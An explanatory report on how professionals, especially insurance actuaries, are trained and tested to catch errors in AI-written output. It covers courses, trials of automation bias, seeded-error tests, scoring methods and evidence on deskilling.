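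The panel was fairly unconcerned about entry-level work, much of which it thought AI could not yet do, though that view predates the agents and benchmarks of 2026. The more immediate problem with its advice is that each of these exercises takes a senior actuary's time. Formal courses are cheaper because they don't, and a firm under pressure to show that it has trained its staff will probably buy the course. The panel warns that organizations sometimes give responsibilities for AI to people without suitable training.

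### Ethics certificates, accountants and mock reviews

Actuaries in the UK can take a certificate in ethical AI from the Chartered Institute for Securities and Investment (CISI), with a discount for members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA). IFoA's *Certificate in Ethical Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists five modules with tests: an introduction to AI, ethics and professional codes, risk management, strategy, and the development of AI at executive level. Learners also work through videos and articles. The certificate also carries the name of the accountancy body ACCA. The content would help someone on a committee that approves AI systems, but it is much less relevant to someone who receives the output.

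ICAEW, the accountants' institute, teaches more practical material. *Generative AI inside and out* was an online class in two three-hour sessions in May 2026, worth six hours of CPD. Accountants learned how generative AI works and how to apply it in their work, with an emphasis on hands-on practice. Practice with a tool shows people some of its mistakes, but only the ones they notice.

A month later, ICAEW published a list of errors to look for in AI-built financial models. A trainer could easily turn it into a good exercise by taking a sound workbook, hiding a sheet, replacing one formula with a fixed number and adding a plug to the balance sheet. The class would review this workbook alongside a different, unaltered one. Because the trainer knows every planted error, she can tell each accountant afterwards which ones they missed.

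In law, some of the training is a penalty. The judge in AFP's report ordered a lawyer to take a three-hour course in using AI after he filed a brief full of errors. The course could easily include an exercise in looking up 20 citations, some invented and others real cases that don't support the argument. If it is only a lecture on the risks, it will repeat what the judge had already told him.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a practical class in much more detail. The three-hour session is designed for people who review AI projects, such as members of research ethics committees and policy experts, and has a parallel version for engineers. It starts with 30 minutes of theory. Groups of up to seven then spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, and everyone discusses the results for 45 to 60 minutes. Participants use a checklist to identify ethical problems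 in a proposed system and choose the most serious. They match each problem to a recognized requirement, such as human oversight or privacy, and choose measures from a prepared list to address it. If time allows, they also look for measures that conflict. Audit logs, for example, improve accountability but create a privacy risk.

These participants review a project, so the class is closer to the governance of AI systems than to output review. In early pilots, though, people who had spotted a problem had trouble linking it to the right requirement, which a trainer who only lectured might never have learned. Prégent and Grinbaum also deliberately keep their checklist incomplete and make participants argue about which concerns deserve attention first, so that using it doesn't turn into box-ticking. This would be a good practice for insurers to copy.

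An insurer could use the same timetable, replacing the project with an AI-written memo that contains planted errors. The trainer would need to score the answers, which is possible because the errors are known in advance, whereas ethical cases have no single right answer. Each person should also write down their own findings before the group of seven talks, much as in judge-first review. Otherwise one sharp member may find everything, and the trainer couldn't tell how well the others can review.

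### What the programmes have in common

| Programme | Audience | Length | Main content | Assessment | Finding errors in AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institutes, AIAI | Insurance staff at any career stage | Three courses of 4–6 weeks; about 7 hours of assignments | AI concepts, uses in insurance, leadership, ethics | Three exams of 50 questions | A stated aim; no assignment devoted to it |
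| CII workshop | Members and non-members | One day | AI concepts, strategy, ethics | CPD credit | Mainly learning about AI |
| Senior insurance apprenticeship | Future claims managers, underwriters and others | About three years | Insurance practice, with AI as one digital tool | Portfolio, often with a discussion or case study | Possible, not required |
| CISI certificate | IFoA members and others | Five modules | Ethics, risk, strategy | Tests | Mainly learning about AI |
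| ICAEW class | Accountants | Six hours | How generative AI works and how to use it | CPD credit | Practice in use, perhaps with some checking |
| Prégent and Grinbaum's session | Reviewers of AI projects | Three hours | Ethical problems and remedies | Group exercise and discussion | Finding problems in a project, not in an output |

The programmes agree fairly closely on what professionals should know about AI but differ much more in what they require learners to do. The next table lists the skills one by one and includes the SOA panel's advice, although that is guidance for mentors, not a course.

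| Skill | Who teaches or recommends it | Usual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how AI works and where it fails | All the courses, in varying depth | Short questions or attendance |
| Recognize bias and other ethical problems | The Institutes, CISI, Prégent and Grinbaum | Short questions; group exercise in the last case |
| Decide whether a task suits AI | The Institutes, CII report, SOA panel | Short questions at most |
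| Use AI tools | The Institutes, ICAEW, apprenticeship | Short questions, attendance or portfolio |
| Protect data when using them | Apprenticeship | Performance, through the portfolio |
| Check a colleague's work | Apprenticeship | Performance, through the portfolio or discussion |
| Question an AI system's output | The Institutes, CII report, SOA panel | Short questions at most |
| Recompute a result and test how a model behaves | SOA panel | A mentor's opinion |
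| Notice what an AI draft leaves out | SOA panel, in general terms | None specified |

The skills near the bottom of this table are the ones that would have caught the errors in the reserving memo, but they have the weakest tests. Much of the reason is cost. A computer can mark 50 short questions for thousands of candidates, but to test these skills, someone with experience has to write a memo with a realistic flaw and judge each candidate's reasons for accepting the rest. The writer also has to replace the memo once candidates start telling one another where the error is.

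Awareness courses are still useful. A claims handler who has never heard that AI systems invent policy clauses has no reason to look for invented ones, and just seven hours of study can give her that reason. But the SOA's panel points to a risk in offering only this training. It mentions the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little exposure to a subject overestimate how well they understand it, and suggests that many new users of AI go through such a stage. A short certificate course might leave some people in it. Nobody has measured whether AIAI or any of the other courses does this. It would be easy to check by asking graduates to predict what share of AI errors they will catch and then testing them.

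Such a test should include correct drafts as well as flawed ones. Suppose a trainer hands out ten memos, four with a planted error, and gives a mark for each flawed memo rejected. A learner who rejects all ten gets full marks. If the trainer also deducts a mark for each correct memo rejected, that learner scores minus two. Including correct memos also tests whether learners can suspect a mistake without knowing in advance that there is one, as reviewers at work must.

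The CORA experiment provides a ready format for this, because each doctor recorded an answer before and after seeing the system's. A trainer could use those records to distinguish a doctor who never knew the answer from one who had it right and changed it after seeing the system's. The first doctor needs to study more dermatology than any course on AI would contain, while the second could start by reviewing the citations that persuaded her. Trials would have to establish whether this kind of practice raises detection rates, but even one session would give an employer a measured detection rate, which none of these certificates provides.

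## Trials of training and review procedures

Practice at finding faults in whole AI drafts can improve detection, but in a large 2026 trial the gain was only about ten percentage points, and the participants were students. The evidence for general courses on AI is weaker, and trials of some popular safeguards, such as checklists, are hard to find. Few researchers report how often people wrongly rejected correct output, so some of the gains may come from greater suspicion rather than better judgement.

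### General courses and warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that the AI could do well and some that it could not. Some of the consultants also received a short briefing on writing prompts, but it did not stop them from relying on the AI for tasks beyond its abilities.

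Bad AI advice still misled doctors who had far more training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critically evaluating a model's output. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

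According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the loss.

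Warnings are cheaper than courses, but studies of them have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. These are self-reports, which could differ from what participants actually caught. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. Those students already gave the AI's advice unusually little weight, so warnings had little room to reduce their reliance on it.

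People also seem to be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 pilot, 185 medical students had a lecture on AI and then diagnosed cases before and after using it. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. An employer who asks staff after a course whether AI influenced their work would learn little about whether it helped.

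Teaching people the kinds of question on which a particular model tends to fail might work better than a general lecture. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested this kind of teaching. Participants became better at anticipating the model's errors, but they and the model together did not become more accurate, probably because suspecting that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. That is less of a problem in output review, since an actuary who suspects a reserve is wrong can hold it back and investigate. But the study also found that automated methods for discovering a model's failure patterns need to improve. An insurer would also have to rediscover the patterns whenever its vendor changed the model.

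### Practice with real failures

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. An earlier experiment that Manzey helped run suggests a narrower conclusion. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, but later excluded one who had ignored the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

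Half of the students then practised with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten. After each 20-minute session, the researchers told these students which faults they had detected, to make sure they noticed the aid's failures. All the students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

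| | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

An hour of practice therefore greatly reduced the first error of omission, although the size of the reduction is very uncertain because each group had only about ten students. The practice did nothing to prevent the error of commission. Manzey and colleagues had earlier found roughly the reverse. In their experiment, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when it was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed. If so, a reserving course would need some memos with wrong figures and others that leave something out.

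The second row of the table shows that the untrained students learned almost as much from one real failure as the trained students had from practice. Such a failure does no harm in a simulator, but at an insurer it could be a misstated reserve.

More checking also helped, but it was not always enough. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had typically examined 89% of the readings needed to verify earlier ones, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Similarly, some doctors read a passage CORA cited and still mistook it for support.

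### Practice on whole drafts

The best evidence on reviewing written work comes from a trial with business students in China. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, randomly assigned 744 undergraduates to four ways of writing reports, of whom 639 finished. Over four weeks, each student wrote four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words. Afterwards, without using AI, they reviewed the same AI-written report of about 1,200 words, which contained 12 planted errors. Four were invented or misrepresented citations, four were logical fallacies, and four were conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

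| How the students had worked | Share of the 12 errors caught |
|---|---|
| AI drafted; the student evaluated and revised the whole draft | 61.2% |
| The student drafted; AI evaluated | 52.5% |
| The student drafted; AI revised; the student accepted or rejected each change | 50.8% |
| No AI | 51.1% |

The students who had evaluated whole drafts caught about 7.3 of 12 errors, and the others about 6.2. The gain was similar for all three types of error. Students got credit for an error only if they correctly explained what was wrong. Fan and Chang also adjusted for correct passages that students marked as errors. An insurer could copy both scoring rules.

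Students who accepted or rejected individual changes had to give a reason for every decision, yet they became no better at finding errors than students who had never used AI. The model's changes had already directed their attention to particular sentences. Many firms will probably review AI edits this way, as tracked changes in a document, and they shouldn't assume that it teaches their staff to check a whole memo.

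Some students avoided the practice by asking the model to make the judgement for them. In the group that had to evaluate AI drafts, 28% of the prompts did this, for example by asking what was wrong with a paragraph. Students with a stronger habit of handing judgement to AI did this more and caught fewer errors in the test. An insurer that tells its actuaries to review a draft could find that some have asked a chatbot to do it. Asking the actuaries how the work went would not help, since the students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught.

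The trial has some limits as a guide to professional training. Fan and Chang tested the students straight after the last report, so the improvement may fade. Four long reports are a lot of work for finding one more error out of 12. The practice drafts were ordinary AI output, so teachers had no list of seeded errors to show each student what she had missed. Such feedback seems to have helped in the spacecraft simulator and might well increase the gain here, but a trial with professionals would have to confirm that.

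### Judging first and other forced pauses

Judge-first review is an example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, meaning any step that makes people think before they accept a computer's advice. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps on people making decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Fan and Chang recount that the steps reduced over-reliance, but participants found them effortful and disliked them. Because these were quick decisions with one right answer, the results are only a rough guide to reviewing a reserve.

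Later results from medicine give judge-first review some support. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but were more likely to do so when they saw the AI's suggestion early and had little help interpreting it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, AI improved diagnoses whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

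Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is not enough to protect a reviewer from the AI's errors. The doctors who used CORA did this, yet in the 48 decisions where they were initially right and the system was wrong, they abandoned the right answer 17 times. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it is impossible to tell whether answering first helped doctors keep the right answer in any of the other 31.

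An alternative is to show the reviewer the AI's evidence but not its judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help for raters, people who label items. When the AI was wrong and raters saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements together, their odds of a correct label were about 54% lower than with no help. A rater who is normally right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would then be right about 65% of the time. Without the judgements, any fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

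Withholding the AI's answers also has a drawback, because people lose help when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI was unsure, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw its top two answers scored 17.4 points higher than unaided people where the AI was right. Where it was wrong they scored 5.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Others answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed no sign of over-reliance, but where the AI was right they scored 25.1 points below the first group and about 8 points below unaided people. If an insurer's memos are usually right, it would want a review procedure that keeps more of the benefit of seeing the AI's answers.

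The task people are given during a pause may matter more than the pause's length. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five projects, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to examine the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what-if questions, some did both, and some had no pause. Those who examined only the assumptions judged most accurately whether there was an error, followed by those who did both, those who had no pause, and those who considered only the what-if questions. The ranking is tentative because most of the differences in how often people accepted a flawed draft were too small to rule out chance, but it does not support the idea that adding more questions makes a review safer.

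Huang and colleagues warn that any mandatory check can use up scarce time, become a formality, or attach a reviewer more firmly to a mistaken first view. In the reserving example, suppose the actuary also forgets the 1.1 factor and records an estimate of 2,100 for the 2025 accidents. The memo's 2,100 will then look like confirmation. Or suppose she correctly calculates a reserve of 1,090, but a better memo gives 1,280 because payments have slowed. She may look for reasons to dismiss the memo because she has already committed to her own figure in writing.

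In a busy office, the bigger danger is probably that reviewers complete the checks without thinking carefully. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol for accountants that records an independent estimate, then links the AI's claims to their sources, then requires structured verification and a documented conclusion. A reviewer who has to enter her own estimate before opening the memo could type in last quarter's figure with a small increase. The record could show that the estimate came first, but not how much thought went into it. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the protocol improves accountants' judgements.

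A sensible compromise is to require judge-first review only for the few numbers that matter most, and to compare some of those estimates with the reviewer's working. For example, the actuary could estimate the 2025 total herself and read the rest of the memo as usual.

### Checklists and second reviewers

Checklists such as ICAEW's are cheap and could plausibly help a reviewer who would otherwise forget to look for hidden sheets, but evidence that they raise the detection rate for AI errors is hard to find. In Fan and Chang's trial, every student received the same training in a marking rubric and completed practice items with it, so they all had a list of what good work should contain. Those who then had no practice on whole AI drafts still missed about half of the errors. A rubric for reports isn't a checklist of AI faults, but the result suggests that knowing what to look for is only part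 of the skill.

An insurer could run a simple, direct trial of the checklist by giving the same memos, some flawed and some sound, to reviewers with and without it, and comparing the errors they catch, the false alarms they raise and the time they take. The memos should include some errors that aren't on the checklist, since using it might draw attention away from them.

Adding a second reviewer is more expensive, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. The reviewer described at the beginning catches 30 of 40 errors in 1,000 outputs. If her colleague is equally good and their misses are unrelated, he will catch 7 or 8 of the remaining 10, which raises the joint detection rate to about 94%. But if six of those 10 come from a change in the claims department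 that neither reviewer has heard of, he can catch at most four.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. The first reviewer wrongly flags 48 correct outputs, and the second, at the same 5% rate, will flag another 46 of those she passed. Together they send back almost twice as many sound drafts as she would alone. Choosing a second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a claims manager, would help.

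### AI systems that warn the reviewer

A more promising approach is to have other AI systems warn the reviewer about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 72 doctors, all of whom had AI training. Each doctor assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating of its advice with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models made by different developers.

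The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is roughly half the drop that flawed advice caused in doctors' scores in the 2025 trial, though the model and the participants differed. The score covers all six cases, so it includes any harm the lights did in the three with sound recommendations. The researchers gave the benchmark figure and the lights together, so their trial can't show which of the two helped.

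Testing with deliberate errors may also make this method look more effective than it is, because a second model can probably recognize a mistake that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to share. An insurer should therefore test such lights on mistakes its own system has made.

False alarms from an AI checker may be tolerable if people can dismiss them quickly. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested a checker on 800 consecutive emergency department reports, which contained 117 errors, mostly omissions. Only 56.5% of the checker's alerts were correct, yet reviewing reports with its help was faster than proofreading without it. A radiologist can often resolve an alert by glancing at the report again, but an actuary might need an hour to check an alert about a growth factor.

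The greater worry is a wrong draft that gets a green light. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms in which the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, radiologists working without AI had a sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) 32% higher than those working with it. The lack of an AI warning seems to have reassured the second group. Reviewers who have learned to trust green lights may likewise read memos that get one less carefully.

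Heat maps, which highlight the part of an image that influenced the AI, are a less elaborate form of help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which researchers manipulated some of the AI results shown to radiologists. The least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of the manipulated cases with the AI alone and in 20.0% with heat maps added. Even with heat maps, the most experienced made biased decisions in about one manipulated case in six. These results are more encouraging than the earlier research in which explanations mainly persuaded people. Perhaps reviewers can spot an error when a heat map highlights the wrong part of a breast or lung, whereas a fluent paragraph about a reserve has no such obvious sign of error.

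### Testing reviewers with known errors

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and if she lets it through, it shows what she missed. Employers can measure detection rates during ordinary shifts, and screeners get the feedback that reviewers of AI output normally lack. The images also make threats appear more often, which probably helps screeners stay alert.

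Breast screening programmes such as Britain's use a separate test. Readers regularly assess sets of mammograms whose correct diagnoses are already known from biopsies or later examinations, and then see how they did. Each set includes both cancers and healthy cases, so the test measures false alarms as well as detection. The 60 mammograms that Hall describes are a similar set with AI advice added, which misses a cancer in 14 cases and gives a false alarm in 14 others.

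An insurer could put seeded memos in the normal workflow or run a separate test. Using the normal workflow is more realistic, but someone has to make sure none of the seeded memos reaches the accounts or a customer. A separate test is safer, but people know they are being tested and will probably try harder. Old accident years could supply some of the material, because the claims have settled and the insurer knows what they cost. The examiner would still have to judge the original reasoning, since a sound estimate can turn out wrong through bad luck.

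Seeded errors differ from natural ones even when carefully designed. Researchers testing the radiology checker inserted 127 errors into reports, based on common patterns, and acknowledge that these couldn't capture the variety of real mistakes. The errors were also more densely packed than in practice. The researchers treat their results as a stress test, and an insurer could reasonably treat the results of its own trials the same way.

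Reviewers should complete part of the test without the AI draft, to distinguish those the draft misled from those who couldn't have done the calculation themselves. Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that detection tests can reveal both automation bias and unnoticed failures of an automated checker.

### Scoring the test

A fair score has to combine detection with false alarms. In the model that Gan and Gan use, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no improvement in skill. This is standard signal detection theory. It assumes that each draft arouses some degree of suspicion, that flawed drafts arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags everything above a threshold. With bell-shaped curves of equal width for flawed and sound drafts, her skill is the distance between their centres:

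d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the reviewer with a 75% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. If she lowers her threshold until she flags 10% of sound drafts, the same d′ gives a detection rate of about 85%. A course that moved her from the first pair of rates to the second would raise her detection rate by ten percentage points, as much as Fan and Chang's practice did, without making her any better at telling sound drafts from flawed ones. That may still be worthwhile if missed errors have serious consequences, but an employer could get the same result by telling her to be more cautious.

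Small tests also leave a lot to luck. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 seeded errors, her score is 80%, but the 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Someone whose true rate was 56% would have about a 2.5% chance of finding 16 or more, and someone whose true rate was 94% would have about the same chance of finding 16 or fewer. The interval narrows slowly as the test grows:

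| Errors found | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Measuring a reviewer's false-alarm rate also requires a large test. If a reviewer wrongly flags one of 20 sound memos, her observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. A test of that size can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who wrongly flags about a quarter of sound memos.

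Measuring improvement takes even more material. To have an 80% chance of showing that a course had raised detection from 70% to 80%, an insurer would need nearly 300 seeded errors each for the trained and untrained groups. It could divide them among many reviewers, but if ten people all read the same 30 flawed memos, their 300 answers cover only 30 errors, and a few unusually easy memos would raise everyone's score. Few insurers could write 600 realistic memos, so several would probably have to pool their tests or have a professional body run one for all of them.

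A test of 20 errors is therefore more useful for teaching an individual reviewer than for examining her, and employers shouldn't use it to decide whether she keeps her job. Even if her overall score is uncertain, the test can show her that she keeps missing a particular kind of error, such as omissions.

### Durkin's proposals for actuaries

In November 2026 Tom Durkin, head of insurance consulting at the actuarial firm LCP, proposed ways to keep human review effective, but he reported no trial of them.

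He would match the review to the risk. An insurer should ask how reliable the output needs to be, what happens if it is wrong, how easily anyone could detect an error, and how widely people will use the AI. A draft internal report would then get a lighter check than a pricing model for live business. He doubts that a generic checklist can do this. However, the risk of an error is hard to estimate in advance when nobody can easily detect it.

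Durkin also wants actuaries to stop reviewing a new model for every task. AI can write a model in minutes that takes days to review properly, so he suggests using AI to build reusable components, testing those thoroughly, and then checking only how people apply or change them. A tested chain-ladder component would not have dropped the 1.1 factor from the reserving memo. It would still have produced the doubtful 1,090, but the actuary would have spent less time on arithmetic and had more time to ask the claims department about the slower payments.

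For individual judgements, Durkin proposes that the system point out an unusual pattern, present alternative assumptions and show the effect of each. The actuary could then concentrate on whether the judgement makes sense. The experiment on examining assumptions offers tentative support for this. But the people who saw an AI's top two answers gained little when the AI was wrong, and an actuary could likewise pick the more reasonable of two bad options. Durkin anticipates this, and says that actuaries must be free to challenge the options as well as choose between them. They also need the time and authority to disagree. One small step would be to give them space to reject all the options and explain why.

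Finally, he suggests that firms test the review process, perhaps by checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases. An insurer could start with this proposal, because it needs the results to judge his other proposals. To evaluate a move to reusable components or a new screen of alternative assumptions, it could give memos with planted errors to one group of actuaries before the change and the same memos to another group after it, then compare how many of the important errors each group catches and how long each takes.

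## Whether the ability to check survives when AI does the routine work

Judge-first review works only if the reviewer can reach an answer without the AI system. An actuary who has let an agent run chain-ladder for five years may no longer be able to. The best evidence on this comes from doctors, and it is mixed. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found less after they had started using it than they had before, but a larger trial found no lasting change. Comparable measurements of insurance staff are hard to find. Much of the worry in the professions is about juniors who may never learn the work.

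### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on her screen as she works. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using such a system but still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

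Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, but the design can't show that the doctors lost skill. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The unaided rate would also have fallen if doctors tended to switch the AI on for higher-risk patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may still have been able to spot adenomas but searched less thoroughly because they were used to the AI pointing things out. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on. A hospital could correct careless searching with reminders and feedback, but it would need to retrain doctors who had lost the skill.

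*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, including any growth and not only adenomas.

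| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first. The less experienced doctors seem to have gained 4.4 points, but the gain nearly disappears in a statistical model that accounts for differences between doctors. Three of these doctors, all with below-average initial rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

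This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which overlaps with the range from Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden some loss.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, an average over the whole last phase would hide a poor first week. An insurer's actuaries would usually be in the Polish doctors' position, using AI for most of their work and occasionally having to manage without it.

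Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year observational study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones changed little. Ordinary learning complicates this result too, and more so because the study lasted longer.

### What is known about insurance staff

Data from insurers covers how much people use AI and what their employers expect from it. In *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, Ingram cites a summer 2025 Society of Actuaries survey in which about 80% of respondents used AI, most of them for less than five hours a week. That little use is unlikely to make anyone forget how to estimate a reserve, though use has probably grown since then. Long-term measurements of what accountants or claims handlers can do without AI seem equally scarce.

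On 1 December 2026 the Society of Actuaries (2026) announced the first report from its research institute's Foresight Project with MIT FutureTech, on AI and the future of the actuarial profession. Rosanes (2026) describes the research as exploratory in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*. The research finds that governance frameworks are straining under generative AI because firms built them for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. If the frameworks catch less, more depends on the person who checks each output, but the finding doesn't show whether that person's skill is holding up.

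### Losing a skill and never learning it

Suppose an insurer has ten actuaries who learned reserving by hand. Each year one retires, and a graduate who has only ever worked with AI agents takes her place. After five years half the team can't check a reserve without AI, although nobody has lost the skill. A test of unaided work would give the same result if five experienced actuaries had lost it through lack of practice. Those actuaries might need only a refresher, but the graduates would have to learn the method from the beginning. An employer therefore needs earlier test results, or at least training records, to tell whether its staff lost the skill or never learned it.

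The claim that AI is removing the work through which juniors learned rests mostly on testimony. *Actuaries face an AI reckoning* (Davis, 2026) presents Philip Natoli's view that faster AI models raise the stakes for actuarial trust and talent. Frederic Ling of Liberty Mutual has a similar concern, that junior underwriters will present shallow AI analysis convincingly. These views from inside the industry deserve attention, but neither measures what juniors can do.

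Winston Taylor's *Closing The Practice-readiness Gap In The AI Era* (2026), an article from a US law firm, gives the clearest account of how the ability to check would be lost. According to the article, junior lawyers used to learn judgement by repeating lower-risk work. As AI takes over routine tasks, they may get less of this practice while clients and partners expect more sophisticated work from them sooner. They would have to manage AI systems before they were experienced lawyers.

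The same could easily happen in a claims department. A new handler might once have settled 200 windscreen claims in her first few months. She would have learned what a normal invoice looks like, and a mistake would have cost a few hundred pounds. If an AI system settles those claims, the first ones she sees are the odd ones it couldn't handle, and she has to judge whether a claim is unusual without having seen many ordinary ones.

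AM Best, a credit rating agency that specializes in insurance, surveyed more than 150 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on insurers' behalf) for a report published in April 2026. It found that 37% expected to move employees to higher-value work, while 31% expected no material change in staffing. Moving experienced people to harder work makes sense because they already have the judgement it needs, but the survey results don't show how firms expect new recruits to acquire that judgement.

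Routine work did not always teach judgement, either. A junior who spends two years copying figures from one spreadsheet to another gets very little practice in it. There is also some evidence that AI can help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI with doctors who had trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures in the AI-trained group's later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

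The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the AI was on, but that improvement did not clearly last. So a manager who sees a junior's work improve with an AI assistant can't assume that the junior is learning, and would have to look at work the junior has done without the assistant to find out.

### Simulation and designed practice

An employer could also let AI take the routine work and give juniors exercises instead. Gan and Gan point out that keeping a skill doesn't require keeping every task people used to learn it from. They cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice did better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills.

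Exercises have an advantage over live work for rare problems. A slowdown in claims payments might affect an insurer's reserves once in ten years, so an actuary could reach a senior position without having dealt with one. A trainer can set six cases in a week, some with a slowdown and some with only a misleading note, and then tell the trainee which ones she got right. In live reserving, she would rarely find out so quickly, because claims take years to settle.

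An exercise includes only the problems its designer thought of. Gan and Gan say employers have to assess, task by task, whether exercises reproduce the range of cases found in routine work. A department that settles 10,000 claims a year will see combinations of policy, damage and customer that no trainer would invent. Exercises built from old files with the outcomes hidden would preserve more of that variety and cost less to prepare.

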